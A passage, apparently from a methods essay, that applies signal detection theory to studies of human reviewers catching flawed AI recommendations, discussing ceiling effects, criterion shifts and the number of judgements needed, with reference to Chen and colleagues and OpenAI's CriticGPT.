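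The ceiling also makes it hard to tell a lower criterion from worse discrimination. If the models had only lowered their criterion, they should have missed about one flawed recommendation in 285. If the detailed account had made only correct recommendations look worse, discrimination would have fallen, and the models should still have missed about four flawed ones, as they did with no account. They missed none, which fits a lower criterion better. But the comparison depends on a handful of misses, and because each model judged each recommendation three times, the four misses with no account could have come from just two combinations of model and request.

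Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the visible evidence kept the hit rate at its ceiling, and they suggest testing errors that are harder to uncover. A study of critiques could use flaws that unaided reviewers catch about 60% to 80% of the time, which would leave room for critiques to either improve or worsen detection.

The same few misses affect Chen and colleagues' estimate that the detailed account would be worthwhile only if a miss were about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. That figure applies when half of the recommendations are flawed. If only 5% were flawed, a miss would have to be about 285 times as bad.

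### How many judgements are enough?

Suppose unaided reviewers have a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a given gain in d′ at the usual 5% significance level. Each group then needs roughly this many judgements of flawed items, and as many again of sound ones:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × [V(H) + V(F)] ÷ gain²

V(p) = p × (1 − p) ÷ (height of the standard bell curve at z(p))²

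V measures how imprecise each rate is after conversion to z. It is 1.61 for a hit rate of 60% and 2.04 for a false-alarm rate of 20%. Detecting a gain of 0.3 therefore takes about 640 flawed and 640 sound judgements per group. Detecting a gain of 0.5 takes about 230 of each, and detecting a gain of 0.15 takes about 2,500 of each. For a hit rate of 99%, V is 13.9, almost nine times its value at 60%, which is another reason to avoid flaws that nearly everyone catches.

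These figures treat all judgements as independent. On that assumption, 32 reviewers per group would be enough if each judged 20 flawed and 20 sound items. But reviewers differ in ability, and if their true d′ values have a standard deviation of 0.4, each group needs about 60 reviewers, or 1,200 judgements of each kind. Having every reviewer work both with and without critiques avoids most of this increase. The number of different items also matters, because 640 judgements of the same ten programs would be weak evidence about other programs.

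A study needs even more judgements when flaws are rare. If 5% of items are flawed, detecting a gain of 0.3 takes about 300 judgements of flawed items and 5,700 of sound ones per group, nearly five times as many in total as when half are flawed.

If each review took 50 minutes, as in OpenAI's CriticGPT experiment, even the basic study, with two groups of 1,280 judgements each, would take over 2,100 hours. Each additional control group would add more than 1,000 hours. Shorter items would make the extra control groups more practical, though critiques might help less when reviewers have less material to search.
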